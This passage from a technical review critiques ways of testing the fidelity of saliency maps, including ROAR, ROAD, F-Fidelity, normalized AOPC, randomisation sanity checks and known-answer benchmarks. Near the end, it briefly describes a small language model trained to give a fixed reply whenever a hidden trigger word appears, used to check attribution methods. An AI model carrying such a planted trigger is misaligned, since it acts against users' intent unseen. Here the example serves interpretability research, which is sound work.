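They conclude that infidelity generally agrees with the human results. But each method received only 32 answers, so the first three differ by about one correct answer each, and all three are close to guessing. The evidence for agreement comes almost entirely from the fitted map. The researchers also gave that map an advantage by fitting it to perturbations that removed the left or right half of the image, the same halves where they had put the picture and the caption. The experiment shows that infidelity can lead to a useful map when the evaluator already knows which parts of the input to compare. In an ordinary photograph, the evaluator usually doesn't know this.

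## Retraining and other repairs to the removal test

Infidelity, the AOPC and most other fidelity measures depend on how a network responds to altered images. If a grey square covers the locomotive's engine, the score may fall because the evidence in the engine is gone, or because the square makes the image off-distribution, meaning unlike the training images. Several repairs to the removal test are meant to separate these two causes.

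### How much damage the strangeness does

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used ResNet-50 to measure the problem. The network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the necessary information, but the original network couldn't use it.

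They also built a small dataset with 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, which puts those four last. In a sound test, accuracy should not fall until the 12 useless features are gone. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, it didn't fall until 75% of the features were missing.

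### ROAR trains a new network

Hooker and colleagues call their test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Use the original network to compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
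4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

The further accuracy falls, the better the saliency method scores. On ImageNet and two other large datasets, plain gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. So did SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the values before averaging them, and VarGrad uses their variance.

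Squaring without averaging moved the three basic methods from below random to slightly above it. This suggests that their poor results came partly from the treatment of negative values. An unsquared ranking puts strongly negative pixels last, even though the network may depend heavily on them. Whether a gradient map beat a random ranking therefore depended on how the evaluator turned the map into a ranking.

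ROAR also requires a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five levels with three training runs each, 120 runs in all, so it uses the small images of CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet.

### The new network is not the one that made the maps

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different network from the one the maps explain. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were still very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may contain the same information.

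The second possibility can penalise an accurate map. Suppose the original network recognises locomotives only by the left headlamp, and the map correctly marks it. A new network trained on images with the left headlamp removed can learn to use the right one, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues expect redundancy to show up as a sudden drop in accuracy once every copy of the information has been removed. But an accurate map would give the right headlamp a value of zero, so that drop might come very late. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

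A fall in accuracy is also weaker evidence than Hooker and colleagues suggest. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) erased half of each image in a collection of bird photographs, without using any network to choose the pixels. The retrained network's accuracy was 71% when they erased random pixels and 28% when they erased a single random rectangle of the same total area. ROAR may therefore favour maps whose highest values form compact patches.

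To test this, they blurred saliency maps, a step that uses neither the image nor the network. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues had noticed the same effect when they smoothed their own bottleneck maps, which then did about as well as Grad-CAM.

Information theory shows why this is a problem. If A is the map, Ã the blurred map, X the image, and Z the network together with the saliency method, then

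I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X).

Because blurring a map can't add information about the network, Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score is not, by itself, evidence of a more informative map. This is right, but it doesn't show that the blurred maps are less accurate, since smoothing a noisy measurement can bring it closer to the truth without adding information.

Their constructed example is more decisive. Each image has two random pixels, and the label depends only on the first. The original map marks whichever pixel the model treats as important. A rule that always marks the first pixel contains no information about the model, yet it gets a better ROAR score, because removing that pixel removes all information about the label. ROAR avoids the assumption that a network's outputs are meaningful on images with grey pixels, which were absent from its training data, but it assumes instead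 that the original network relies on whatever information a newly trained network needs to predict the label.

### The shape of the removed area

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, read ROAR as a test of "global fidelity", meaning fidelity over a whole dataset. They found that the removed area can itself reveal the class. For example, a network might have to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. An accurate map marks the object, and the evaluator fills the marked pixels with grey. A retrained network can then answer correctly from the position of the grey area, so accuracy doesn't fall and the accurate map looks poor.

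To see how much this matters, they trained a network on only the outlines of the removed areas, without pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

They propose a less conspicuous fill that replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and diagonal ones 1/12. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

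When removed pixels were filled with the mean colour, removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first gave unrelated rankings of eight saliency methods (rank correlation −0.01). With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. The rankings with and without retraining also became similar (0.84 for most relevant first and 0.94 for least relevant first), so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds per saliency method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. It also tests the original network rather than a retrained one, which avoids the main objection to ROAR.

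But a fill made from neighbouring pixels may not remove much information. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so if a map marks scattered pixels, the fill nearly restores them. It removes more when the map marks a compact area. This may be why Song and colleagues found that blurring a map improved its ROAD result too, in 78 of 81 comparisons.

Removal can still mislead the network when the fill is inconspicuous. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* reports a removal test with a similar fill, in which the score fell fastest at first for integrated gradients and then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are small changes that mislead a network without removing the evidence.

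Rong and colleagues treat agreement between the two removal orders as a sign of a better test, but this is also a heuristic. They concede that perfect agreement might not be desirable, since one method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

### Estimating the artifacts

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, accept that removal disturbs the network and estimate by how much. They replace pixels with those from a blurred copy of the image. A stronger blur removes more information but also disturbs the network more. They chose a blur radius of 14 pixels because they required accuracy to drop to zero when the whole image was blurred.

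Let F be the area above the accuracy curve when the most important pixels go first, and U the same area when the least important go first. Each consists of a part due to lost information and a part due to artifacts. For the artifact part of F, written F_A, they derive the bound

F_A ≤ δ = U + Fˢ − Uˢ,

where Fˢ and Uˢ are the areas they get by applying each map to a different, randomly chosen image. A mismatched map shouldn't identify the important pixels, so both orders should remove equal amounts of information, and any difference between Fˢ and Uˢ should come from artifacts.

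On ImageNet, with up to 20% of the pixels blurred, F was 0.060 for SmoothGrad, 0.057 for SmoothGrad-Squared, 0.048 for integrated gradients, 0.038 for plain gradients and 0.021 for a random ranking. The bound δ was at most 0.004 for the four methods and 0.008 for the random ranking, too small to change the order. All four methods therefore beat random, whereas ROAR had ranked three of them below random on the same dataset and type of network. The two tests use different fills, and only ROAR retrains, so the comparison doesn't show which is right, but it does show that whether these methods are worse than random depends on the test.

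The bound depends on several assumptions. One, that a mismatched map does not mark important pixels, is fairly harmless. Photographers tend to put objects in the centre, so such a map may mark some, but this would only make δ too large. The assumption that matched and mismatched maps cause equally strong artifacts is riskier. Blurring the spokes of a wheel changes an image much more than blurring a clear sky, so a map that follows the object may cause more artifacts on its own image than on another. Brocki and Chung also assume that removing information never raises accuracy, but Schulz and colleagues raised accuracy considerably by blocking information inside a network.

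### Forty ways to remove a region

Blücher and colleagues measured how much the choice of removal affects the result. They ranked six saliency methods and a random order in 40 set-ups, which combined five fills, four numbers of regions (from 25 to 5,000) and two versions of ResNet-50. Removing the most relevant regions first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. They warn that "an adversary can advocate any method" by choosing a suitable set-up.

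To compare the set-ups, they removed random regions and recorded the average probability of the original class. They took a high value to mean the network could still interpret the altered images reliably. The choice of fill affected this value far more than the number or shape of the regions did.

A person can't judge this reliability by looking at the images. The two versions of ResNet-50 had the same architecture, but only the one with more elaborate training still confidently recognised images with large areas in the mean colour. Patches from other training photographs look natural, but they disrupted the network's predictions because they didn't fit the rest of the picture. Fills from an image-generating diffusion model worked best.

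However, a high value can also mean that the fill has put the evidence back. If a locomotive's wheels are removed, for example, a diffusion model may well paint new ones. A fill that restored the original pixels would get the best possible value while removing nothing. A high value therefore doesn't show whether the fill leaves the network undisturbed or fails to remove the information.

They also propose using the area between the two removal curves, as Schulz and colleagues had done. This reduced the number of different rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. Evaluators then have much less room to choose a favourable set-up, but the fill still influences the result. *MambaLIFT* also uses the difference between the two removal orders, and repeats the test with a blurred fill because results depend on the replacement. It specifies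 the mean colour as the main fill in advance, which guards well against picking a fill for its result but doesn't make the mean colour the right choice.

A saliency method can also score higher if it uses the same fill as the test. In a test with a fill computed from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values scored 0.47 when computed with that fill and 0.40 with the mean colour. Both scores were above the 0.35 for layer-wise relevance propagation, so the mismatch didn't change the ranking in this case.

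### Fine-tuning with random holes

In *F-Fidelity* (2024; conference version 2025), Zheng, Shirani and colleagues return to retraining but alter the training images without using saliency maps. They fine-tune one copy of the network on images with random parts missing, up to a share β of the image. To test a map, they remove a random selection of its top-ranked pixels, but never more than β of the image. If β is 10% and an image has 1,000 patches, they remove at most 100, even if the map marks 400 as important.

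The random holes are unrelated to the class, so the network can't learn to infer the class from their shape. The same fine-tuned copy can also be used to test every saliency method. But the cap limits how much is removed, not where. If a map marks one compact object, the holes in the test image will cluster there, while the holes in the fine-tuning images were spread at random. The test images may therefore still fall outside the distribution the network was trained on.

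To check their test, Zheng and colleagues took a reasonable map and made five progressively worse versions by adding increasing amounts of noise, so the correct order of the maps was known. The table shows the rank correlation between this known order and each test's order when the most relevant pixels are removed first. The ideal value is −1.

| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
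|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Random removal of a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels, without the cap or fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the maps in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order, with the noisiest as the best. F-Fidelity did much better but still made mistakes. Recovering a known order is stronger evidence for a test than agreement between two removal orders. But the known order covers only coarse differences, and a test that can detect added noise may still fail to show whether Grad-CAM or integrated gradients is more faithful.

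Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, match the training and test images more closely. They fine-tune the network on a set of images, half of which are missing one random patch. They then remove one patch at a time from each test image, measure how much the logit falls, and calculate the rank correlation between these falls and the saliency map's total value for each patch.

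Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images only slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%, but raised it from 41.9% to 54.0% on images missing the patch whose removal did the most damage. The blank patch itself therefore probably caused much of the earlier damage. The drawback of the close match is that the test never removes two patches together, so it can miss evidence that occurs twice, like the headlamps.

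Hesse and colleagues also found that maps with positive and negative values often did better than maps of absolute values, although squaring had helped in ROAR. Whether it is better to keep the sign seems to depend on the test. Both fine-tuning tests also have a milder form of ROAR's problem, because their results strictly apply to the fine-tuned network, not the original.

### Comparing scores across models

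Even a perfect map can get a low AOPC if the network relies on many features. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two models, each a weighted sum of four features. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. When every feature is 1, both models output 1, and the weights are the true importance values. Yet the correct ranking has an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, excluding the initial zero term.

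They therefore rescale the AOPC between the lowest and highest values that any ranking could achieve for that model and input:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest)/(highest − lowest).

For the two models, the ranges are 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.35 to 0.9. When each range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an AOPC of 0.7 becomes 0.8 for the first model and 0.64 for the second. The ranges also varied widely among real text classifiers. The highest possible AOPC was about 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the former and poor for the latter.

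Rescaling had little effect on the order of saliency methods within one model, but it often changed the order of the models. On a set of news articles, the rank correlation between the old and new orders of the models was only 0.25 when the test removed the most relevant words first. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared unadjusted scores across models, and they think those studies' conclusions may need to be reconsidered.

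*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) had already recommended comparing a map with both a random order and the best order that a search can find. The search can take a lot of computation, since even twelve words have about 479 million possible orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues therefore keep only the most promising partial orders at each step. Keeping five was enough for most of their datasets, but the news articles needed 1,000. They tested only text. By their formula, ranking the roughly 637 squares in one of Samek and colleagues' photographs would take about two million runs of the network, even with only five partial orders kept at each step.

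Rescaling doesn't solve the off-distribution problem, and the search may make it worse. The search looks for the removal order that lowers the score fastest, whether the score falls because evidence is missing or because the altered input is unlike the training data. If the second effect sets the upper limit, an accurate map will look worse than it is.

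## Tests on models and images with a known answer

Zheng and colleagues knew which of their noisy maps should score best, so they could see which removal tests ranked the maps correctly. Other researchers have built models and images with a known answer, so they can check a saliency map or a fidelity measure against it directly. In the simplest check of this kind, researchers destroy what a network has learned and see whether the saliency map changes, as it should if it reflects that learning.

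### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back towards the image. After each step they recomputed the saliency maps and compared them with the originals. They used the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

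Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when no learned weights were left. This casts doubt on the test that Selvaraju and colleagues used, because Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation with occlusion maps in that test.

To show how such maps can look convincing, Adebayo and colleagues compared them with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in an image. An edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its output closely resembles a guided backpropagation map. The outline of a bird seems like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", so a viewer can easily mistake it for evidence about the network.

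A very small network shows why edges appear on a saliency map even if the filter is random. The network applies one 3-by-3-pixel filter at every position, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. For a given filter, the derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive result. In a uniform area this pattern is the same everywhere, so the derivative is too. At an edge the pattern changes, which changes the derivative and makes the edge visible on the map.

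Integrated gradients was harder to classify. The bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, because the method multiplies the gradients by the pixel values and so leaves traces of the image in the map whatever the gradients are. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the values, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Keeping the signs makes sense because they distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, but the evaluator has to decide whether to keep them before the test can produce a result.

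In another check, new networks were trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit, even though these networks could only guess the class of a new digit.

### Why a map that changes can still be wrong

A method could use the network's weights to seed a random-number generator that places dots on the image. Its maps would pass the test because they would change completely when the weights were randomised, but they would be worthless as explanations. So a map must pass the test to reflect learned behaviour, but passing is not sufficient.

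*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem also affects real methods. One of the similarity measures in the 2018 study depends on the covariance between two maps. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of zero, so noisy maps get nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why gradient maps did so well.

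They also ran a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 highest-ranked regions with blurred patches. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, which do poorly under randomisation, clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients. Several of the researchers had helped to invent relevance propagation, but they also give reasons why an accurate map might change only a little:

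- Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact at first. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no accurate map of the altered network should mark the lake.
- Large activations tend to dominate even after random weighting. If one group of activations is at least ten times larger than another group of the same size, the smaller ones have at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a randomised neuron.
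- Some networks have connections that skip layers. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores.

These arguments work best for partial randomisation. They defend guided backpropagation less well, because its maps stayed nearly the same when every layer was randomised. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether a map changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

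The check is still in use. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that randomising the top of a network turned sharply localised maps of a signing hand into a nearly uniform field. This shows that the maps weren't just detecting edges. The check couldn't determine whether to use Grad-CAM or the more compact Grad-CAM++ maps, so the researchers relied partly on the average drop in the score. That measure favours broad maps, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues avoid it because of a known flaw.

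### Shapes on a textured background

Artificial images can provide a complete correct map to compare a saliency map with. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, scattered simple shapes over a background and computed each image's label from the shapes alone. They take the correct map to be one that gives importance only to the shapes. One dataset had a striped background, another a single wood texture, and a third a different texture for each image, chosen from 5,640. They trained a network on each dataset until its predictions were nearly perfect, then tested 13 saliency methods.

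They compared the maps with the correct ones using two measures. The earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one map into the other by moving importance between pixels, and 0 is ideal. The overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two maps' values at each pixel, and 1 is ideal. In the table, RISE covers the image with many random masks and records the score for each.

| Method | Distance, stripes | Overlap, stripes | Distance, varied textures | Overlap, varied textures |
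|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.245 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.053 | 0.099 | 0.022 | 0.202 |
| Gradient | 0.074 | 0.061 | 0.030 | 0.119 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.225 | 0.084 | 0.256 | 0.038 |
| RISE | 0.913 | 0.031 | 0.302 | 0.039 |

Even with a correct map for comparison, the evaluator has to choose how to measure the difference. On the striped images, guided backpropagation ranked first of the 13 methods by distance but seventh by overlap, while Grad-CAM ranked sixth by distance and second by overlap. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that the overlap measure penalises faint noise across the background, which has little effect on the distance.

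It is surprising that guided backpropagation succeeded here after failing under randomisation. This may be because the shapes are both the relevant and the most conspicuous things in these images, so a method that highlights conspicuous objects can do well without depending much on the network. Running an edge detector as a fourteenth method would have tested this.

The correct map here also describes how the researchers computed the label. The network may compute it differently, because several rules can produce the same labels. For example, it might recognise a circle from a short piece of its outline. High accuracy makes it more likely, but not certain, that a network has learned the intended rule, and *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of evaluation methods, recommends reporting accuracy for this reason.

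Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the truth about the data from the truth about the model, and aim for the second. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated images of birds with six parts: beak, eye, feet, tail, wings and body. To measure the importance of the wings, an evaluator generates the same bird without wings and records how far the classifier's score falls. The background behind the wings is known, so the evaluator doesn't have to invent it. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird is within the training distribution. The method works even if the classifier is often wrong, because it calculates importance from the classifier's own scores.

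FunnyBirds therefore avoids the main weakness of removal tests on photographs, but the evaluator still decides what removal means. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the approach to tables of numbers by lowering each feature by a hundredth of its range. In the two-pixel model 2a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 1, lowering each pixel by 0.01 ranks a as more important, while setting each to zero ranks b as more important. The "true" importance is thus close to a gradient map for the tables and to an occlusion map for the birds.

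### Checking the measures with decision trees

The 2022 review describes a "white box check", in which an evaluator applies a saliency method to a model whose reasoning is known and compares the resulting map with that reasoning. A known answer can also test the fidelity measures themselves. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) checked whether maps they considered perfect received perfect scores from the measures.

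Their models were decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about single pixels. The map marks the pixels on the path that an image takes through the tree. They trained one tree on images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and another on similar images with varied textures. Each dataset had 52,000 images of 128 by 128 pixels, of which they used 2,000 to test four measures:

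| Measure | Value they expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, random sets removed | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Correlation, single features removed | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region perturbation (AOPC) | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

They conclude that none of the measures is reliable enough for real use. The measures did behave erratically, with infidelity ranging from 0 to 481 on the black images alone. But the values they expected are questionable. Edin and colleagues showed that the AOPC has no fixed ideal value. Infidelity depends on the size of the map's values, which here aren't in the same units as the tree's output.

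The maps are also not entirely certain, because a tree determines which pixels are on the path but not how important each one is. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues devised a rule that weights each pixel by how well its question sorted the training images. But a question that sorts the training images well can still make no difference to a particular image, if both answers lead to the same prediction. A removal measure would then rightly give that pixel no importance, and the correlation with the "perfect" map would fall.

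The difference in results between the two backgrounds is better evidence against the measures. The maps were made by the same rule in both experiments, but the correlation for random sets fell from 0.787 to 0.298. Covering part of the image with black can change the tree's answers if the background is textured, but not if it is already black. The trees also differed between the experiments, so covering with black may not account for the whole fall.

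### Mosaics of photographs

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, use ordinary photographs and networks. They put four photographs in a two-by-two grid, two from the class they want to explain and two from other classes. If the class is "tabby", positive importance should fall on the cats and negative importance on the other pictures.

Researchers can then use the standard measures for classifiers. Suppose a map places 6 units of positive and 1 unit of negative importance on the cats, and 2 units of positive and 3 units of negative importance on two sports cars. Its precision, the share of the positive importance that is on the cats, is 6/8, or 0.75. Its specificity, the share of the importance on the cars that is negative, is 3/5, or 0.6.

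Fresz and colleagues tested two networks on mosaics of cats and sports cars, mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog, and 10,000 mosaics covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes. No method did well on every measure, and the measures usually ranked the methods differently. On the ImageNet mosaics, the best average specificity for ResNet-50 was below 0.6, while guessing would give 0.5. They recommended relevance propagation and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, but pointed out clear weaknesses in both. They also used reliability tests from psychometrics to check how consistent the rankings were.

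The known answer is only approximate, because the method assumes that the evidence for a class lies mainly in pictures of that class. Precision was much lower for the mountain dogs than for the cats and cars. Accurate maps should produce this difference if the network confuses the breeds, and Fresz and colleagues advise considering the scores together with the network's performance.

Specificity needs the stronger assumption that a picture of a car lowers the score for "tabby". If the score is a logit, the car may have no effect on it. An accurate map would then have values near zero on the cars, and the specificity would depend on the signs of those values. Fresz and colleagues also acknowledge that a method could score well on the measures just by marking a single pixel in the right picture.

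### Unit tests for saliency methods

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) test saliency methods on one network behaviour at a time, as programmers use unit tests to check one small function at a time. They set the weights of small networks by hand so that each has one known behaviour, such as adding up its inputs. They compute the correct importance by setting features to zero, and report each method's mean squared error. The table shows averages over five trials of 1,000 inputs each. Its last column is for ordinary networks trained to imitate the cancelling behaviour, where one feature can switch off the effect of another.

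| Method | Weighted sum | Interacting features | Cancelling features | Cancelling features, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.253 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.574 |

Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same quantity, so the large gap between their errors on the cancelling features probably comes from poor estimates by KernelSHAP, not from different definitions of importance. Tests with a known answer help find faults like this.

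The tests also exposed a software fault. In one network, some features add the same amount to the logit of every class, so they can't affect the probabilities and should get no importance. DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a baseline input, had an average error of 62.9 on this network as implemented in the widely used library Captum. The error fell to zero when Lee and colleagues applied the method to the logits and added the normalisation step from the original DeepLIFT paper.

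### Interacting features need a convention

One objection to all these tests is that knowing exactly how a model works doesn't always settle how important each feature is. Take a model with two features, x and c, that outputs 3x if c is 1 and x if c is 0. When both features are 1, the output is 3. Setting both to zero lowers it to 0, but the share of the fall that belongs to each feature depends on the order of removal:

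| Convention | Importance of x | Importance of c |
|---|---|---|
| Remove x first | 3 | 0 |
| Remove c first | 1 | 2 |
| Average of both orders (Shapley value) | 2 | 1 |

All three rows describe the same formula correctly. For their interacting features, Lee and colleagues remove x first. Once x is zero, c has no effect, so c always gets an importance of zero, even though changing c alone would lower the output from 3 to 1. Integrated gradients matched this convention and had no error. Shapley values give c some of the credit, which counts as an error in the benchmark.

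For the cancelling features, Lee and colleagues use the opposite order. Suppose the output is x, unless c is 1, in which case it is 0. When both features are 1, removing c first raises the output from 0 to 1, and removing x then lowers it back to 0, so c gets an importance of −1 and x gets 1. If x is removed first, both get 0. Lee and colleagues explain that gradient-based methods do badly on their network because the gradients are zero, which gives both features no importance. Those maps would have matched the known answer exactly if it had been computed by removing x first.

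The purpose of the map can justify a convention. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose temperature is normal only because of a fever-reducing drug. A doctor would notice the conflict from values of 1 and −1, but not from two zeros. This is a good reason to prefer their order in this case, but it comes from what the doctor needs to know, not from the model.

Some tests need no such convention. If removing a feature never changes the output, whatever the other features are, it would get zero in every row of the table. Constructed models are therefore most convincing when they test whether a method assigns importance to something irrelevant, as in the test that exposed the fault in Captum.

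### Whether the results carry over

The other main objection is that a method may succeed on a small artificial model and fail on a large network trained on photographs. The results above partly support this. RISE had a distance of 0.913 from the correct map on striped backgrounds but 0.302 on varied textures, with the same shapes and task. On the cancelling features, Shapley value sampling was much better than integrated gradients when Lee and colleagues set the weights by hand, but the two were about equal on trained networks. They suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish.

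They reply that only a handcrafted model is guaranteed to match the expected answer, and that their networks imitate behaviour that also occurs in practice. Failure on a simple case is a warning sign, even if success proves little. But the cancelling features example shows that a failure can also depend on the model's design.

The expected answer is less certain for more realistic networks. Lee and colleagues trained image networks to recognise shapes on backgrounds that gave no clue to the class. With integrated gradients, 95% of the importance fell on the shape for a convolutional network, but only 68% for a vision transformer, a type of network that can combine information from distant parts of an image more freely. They suggest that the transformer may use more of the background, in which case the maps may be right and the expected answer, that only the shape matters, may be wrong.

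The same difficulty arose with a small language model that the researchers trained to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained an unusual trigger word. They made two versions that both responded to the word reliably. When they removed words one at a time and recorded the effect, the trigger word received all of the positive importance in the more aggressively trained version, but only 8% in the other. Since this method measures actual changes in the output, the low share probably means that other words also affected the model's score, despite the trained rule.

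## Do the definitions rank the same maps in the same order?

Two different saliency maps of a model can each be correct under its own convention, even when the model's formula is known. Fidelity measures also follow different conventions, so two measures can disagree about which map is better. A model with three features is enough to show how.

### Two maps of a three-feature model

The model's score is

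s = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4x₃,

where max(x₁, x₂) is the larger of the first two features. The input is (1, 1, 1), so the score is 1.4, and removing a feature sets it to 0. The features x₁ and x₂ work like the locomotive's two headlamps: removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the score by 1. Removing x₃ always lowers it by 0.4.

Map A gives the three features their Shapley values, (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), which split the joint effect of x₁ and x₂ equally. Map B gives them their occlusion values, (0, 0, 0.4). A feature's occlusion value is how much the score drops when that feature alone is removed.

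| Measure | Map A | Map B | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, all three features removed | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| Rank correlation with single-feature occlusion | −1 | +1 | B |
| Mean gap between the two removal curves | +0.05 | −0.05 | A |
| Infidelity, one feature removed at a time | 0.17 | 0 | B |
| Infidelity, x₁ and x₂ removed together | 0 | 1 | A |

Map A has the higher AOPC, which is the average fall from the original score, including the zero fall before any removal. Map A removes x₁ and x₂ before x₃, so its falls are 0, 0, 1 and 1.4, and their average is 0.60. Map B removes x₃ first, so its falls are 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.4, and their average is 0.55. Map B is ahead by 0.4 after one removal, but map A is ahead by 0.6 after two. The ranking depends on the weight of x₃. If it were 0.6 instead of 0.4, map B would have the higher AOPC (0.70 against 0.65).

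The occlusion reference doesn't account for joint removals, so it gives both x₁ and x₂ a value of 0. Map B matches this reference perfectly, and map A ranks the features in the opposite order.

The gap is the average score when the least relevant features are removed first, minus the average when the most relevant are removed first. For map A, the scores are 1.4, 1.0, 1.0 and 0 with the least relevant first, and 1.4, 1.4, 0.4 and 0 with the most relevant first. The differences are 0, −0.4, 0.6 and 0, which average 0.05. Map B ranks the features in the reverse order, so its gap is −0.05. In this example the gap equals the difference between the two AOPC values, so it adds no evidence.

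Infidelity compares the predicted falls in the model's output with the actual ones. If we remove the features one at a time, map A predicts falls of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, but the actual falls are 0, 0 and 0.4, so its mean squared error is 0.17. Map B makes no error. If we remove x₁ and x₂ together, the output falls by 1, as map A predicts. Map B predicts no fall, so its squared error is 1.

All these reversals occur because the model takes the maximum of x₁ and x₂. If it added them instead, the Shapley and occlusion values would be the same, so there would be only one map to evaluate.

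The replacement value can also prevent these measures from distinguishing the two maps. If the evaluator replaces removed features with 1, nothing changes, because every feature is already 1. The AOPC and the gap are then 0 for both maps, and the rank correlation is undefined because all the occlusion values are equal. Infidelity is also 0 for both, since the amount subtracted from each feature is 0. The same thing happens when an evaluator covers a black locomotive with black pixels.

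Shanklin and colleagues prove that measures can disagree even more. Their model has four features and a score of 20, and adding a feature never lowers the score. They compare three maps on infidelity when one feature is removed at a time, and on two measures that use only a map's two top-ranked features. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when those two features are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those two remain.

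| Map | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map ranks best on one measure. The first map lists the exact effects of removing single features, but it ranks last on the other two.

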